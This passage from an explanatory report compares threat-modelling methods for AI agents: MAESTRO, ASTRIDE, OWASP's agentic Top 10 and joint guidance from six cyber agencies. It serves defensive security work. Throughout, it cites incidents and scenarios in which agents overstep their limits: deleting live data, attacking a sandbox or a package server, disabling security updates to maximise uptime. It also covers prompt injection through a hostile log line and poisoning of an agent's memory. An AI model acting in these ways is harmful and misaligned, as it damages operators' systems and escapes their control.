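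The first test replayed traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets a second. This increased the time between the agent's dashboard updates from the normal seven or eight seconds to more than 13. (Another passage gives the increase as about thirteenfold, which doesn't fit the other figures.) The second test added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent then recorded traffic for longer whenever it suspected a problem, which produced very large files and slowed detection.

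Both weaknesses are real, but the tests provide little evidence about MAESTRO's usefulness. Heavy traffic can slow any monitoring program, and an engineer could have thought of that test without a seven-layer framework. The researchers edited the history file by hand, so they showed how false memories affect the agent but not how an outsider would plant them. They also ran everything on a single machine, so they did not test the threat of one agent sabotaging another.

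*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool use and interference with the model's reasoning, so an analyst would have an obvious place to put the hostile log line. But STRIDE's categories describe what an attack achieves, while "A" describes what it targets, so an injection that gains extra permissions belongs in two categories.

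ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several vision-language models list threats from a diagram of the system, and another language model combines their lists. To train the vision-language models, Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 synthetic records, setting aside a sixth for testing. In one example, a model that had spotted only prompt injection before training also identified poisoned context and unsafe tool use afterward.

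They describe the platform as accurate, but the evidence consists of training curves and examples like this one. They don't report what share of real threats the models found or how many reported threats were false alarms. The training curves also showed signs of overfitting, so the models may have learned peculiarities of the synthetic records. Diagrams can also leave out important permissions. For example, PocketOS could have drawn its system correctly without showing what its domain token could delete.

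### OWASP's Top 10

Many companies will start from a published catalogue and never run a full modelling exercise. One such catalogue is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released on 10 December 2025. It had more than 100 contributors, and an expert board with members from bodies including NIST and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed it. The Top 10 is a short guide to the main risks, and OWASP's longer *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* covers the wider range of threats and defences.

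*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, defines the ten entries. The examples in the right-hand column are not OWASP's.

| Entry | What happens | An incident or experiment that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent tries to do | The hostile log line |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Scaling checkout to zero copies |
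| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | PocketOS's domain token |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component changes the agent's behaviour | The destructive instruction in Amazon's Q extension |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | An agent's script attacking its sandbox |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information influences later tasks | The network agent's false attack history |
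| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | One agent accepts another's message without proper checks | The planted email request that passed between CaMeL agents |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Matsuoka's model of compromise spreading between groups |
| 9. Human–agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | The supplier payment, if a user had confirmed $9,000 |
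| 10. Rogue agents | A misaligned or compromised agent acts like a malicious insider | The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face |

The list is easy to remember and covers much of what has gone wrong so far. A restart loop in a single agent is again hard to place, because cascading failures involve several connected agents and the definition of tool misuse refers to someone manipulating prompts or privileges.

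Filing an incident under the wrong catalogue entry can also lead a company to choose the wrong fix. Sotiropoulos uses the Replit deletion as the example of a rogue agent, which might lead a company to buy better behavioural monitoring. Someone who files it under identity and privilege abuse would remove the agent's write access to live data, which is the more reliable fix.

Agreement between OWASP's list and MAESTRO is weak evidence for either, because the groups behind them overlap and may overlook the same threats. Huang contributed to the Top 10, and Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO*, a reference based on an earlier OWASP guide, presents the method as a complement to OWASP's threat list.

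### The six-agency guidance

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced a second widely used kind of catalogue on 1 May. It had written *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance groups risks by where they come from, in five categories:

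- Privilege risks arise when an agent has too much access. In one scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's rights.
- Design and configuration risks include permission checks that happen only at start-up, so that an old approval still works after circumstances change.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that misread a goal or find a harmful shortcut. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.
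- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, where a small coordination fault can multiply requests until the system runs out of resources.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can establish which one caused the error.

The restart loop is easier to place in the agencies' categories, because their behaviour category doesn't require an attacker. OWASP names particular attacks more precisely, which makes it more useful for writing tests. A security team could use the agencies' categories to plan a deployment and OWASP's entries to choose which attacks to try.

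The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Restarting a shop's checkout service during an outage is unlikely to qualify as low-risk, so many operations teams already use agents for more than the guidance recommends. The guidance also gives advice for high-stakes actions, which suggests that the agencies expected this.

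ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions, but this helps only if the agents are unlikely to make the same mistake. Agents built on the same model and reading the same poisoned log might all approve a bad restart. One agent's approval can also sway another, as it did during the attack on Hugging Face.

The guidance recommends threat modelling with up-to-date catalogues, but warns that existing ones may miss attacks unique to agents. It names OWASP's project and MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attack techniques against AI systems. For problems that arise between components, it recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security version, STPA-Sec.

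STPA comes from safety engineering. An analyst lists the losses to prevent, then examines the commands that could lead to them. For the command "restart checkout", the analyst asks what would happen if the agent failed to send it when it was needed, sent it when a restart would do harm, sent it at the wrong moment or kept sending it. The last case is almost exactly the restart loop. STPA takes longer than reading a list of ten risks, but an operator could apply it to just the few commands that can cause an outage.

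### How to judge a threat model

A company choosing between these methods can judge each resulting threat model by what it covers, whether it states its assumptions, how closely analysts agree, whether it makes predictions that could prove wrong, and whether it is revised after incidents.

Coverage is the share of real threats that a threat model includes. Nobody knows the full number of threats, but two teams working separately can estimate it. Suppose one team finds 40 threats, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80 per cent. If it found the same share of all threats, the total is about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Together the teams found 46, which would leave about four undiscovered.

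This estimate is usually too low, because both teams find the obvious threats and overlook the obscure ones. The same reasoning would imply that the catalogue in the payment study was complete, since every STRIDE-GPT scenario matched something in it. That is hard to believe, because both analyses started from the same description of the system. Broad entries also inflate coverage. For example, the single entry "the agent does something harmful" would cover every incident in this field but would not help anyone prevent one.

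Readers can tell when an analysis applies if its assumptions are explicit. Aviv and colleagues explicitly assume that standard cryptography works, that developers follow the protocol's cryptographic rules, and that the screen where the user approves a payment doesn't run on a language model. A company that uses a language model to explain payments on that screen would know that it needs a new analysis. The assumption that "agents may behave unexpectedly" is sensible but too vague to test. Podala Narasimha's assumption that an attacker fully controls the agent is more useful because a tester can send any request the agent could send and see what gets through.

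Different analysts should also reach similar results from the same information. In the payment study, eight people each rated the severity of 15 threats from the catalogue, and their ratings led to the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. This is strong agreement about severity, but the raters were given the threats, so it doesn't show that they would have found the same ones. Assigning threats to MAESTRO's layers may be less consistent. Zambare and colleagues gave four of their ten threats different primary layers in two tables of the same paper.

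High agreement doesn't make a score sensible. The payment study rated each threat out of ten for conventional severity, and out of ten for how much agent features such as autonomy contribute to it. It combined them as follows:

score = 0.97 × (conventional severity + agent factors) ÷ 2

The factor is 0.97 because these were demonstrations, not attacks seen in production. Under this formula, the worst possible conventional flaw, with a severity of 10 and no agent factors, scores 4.9 and counts as medium. Reusing an old mandate has a conventional severity of 8.9 but scores only 6.3 in the simplest architecture. An operator who ranked all repairs by this score could leave some of the most urgent until last, even if every analyst agreed on the numbers.

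A good threat model also makes predictions that a test can contradict, such as "No text in the logs can cause more than three restarts of checkout in an hour." A tester can check that by requesting a fourth restart. No test can contradict a claim like "Tool misuse is possible." Claims about what an agent will probably do have to be tested over repeated runs, as in sandbox tests.

One prediction in the network-monitoring study failed. The researchers rated poisoning of the agent's knowledge as hard to exploit, which gave it a score of 9 out of 27, tied for the lowest of the ten threats. After testing the attack themselves, they described it as low-effort and high-impact. Raising the exploitability rating from 1 to 3 would raise the score to 27, level with the top threat, but the published table still shows 9.

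A team should make that kind of correction after a test or an incident. For incidents, the six agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which examines why a whole system allowed an accident. After the break-in at OpenAI's package mirror, investigators using CAST would have asked why the evaluations kept producing agents that attacked the server, and who had the authority to stop them.

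In June 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expanded the MAESTRO framework from seven layers to ten and opened it for peer review. The companion paper, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), groups the layers into three domains, the last of which covers governance and accountability. The payment and network studies used the seven-layer version, so anyone comparing them with a newer analysis has to check which version a layer number refers to.

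An operator can learn from an incident without adopting a new framework. After a restart loop, the team could add one row to its threat model with the cause, the new limit on restarts and the date someone last tested that limit. If the loop happens again, the team can tell from the row whether it had overlooked a cause, set the limit too high or never tested it.
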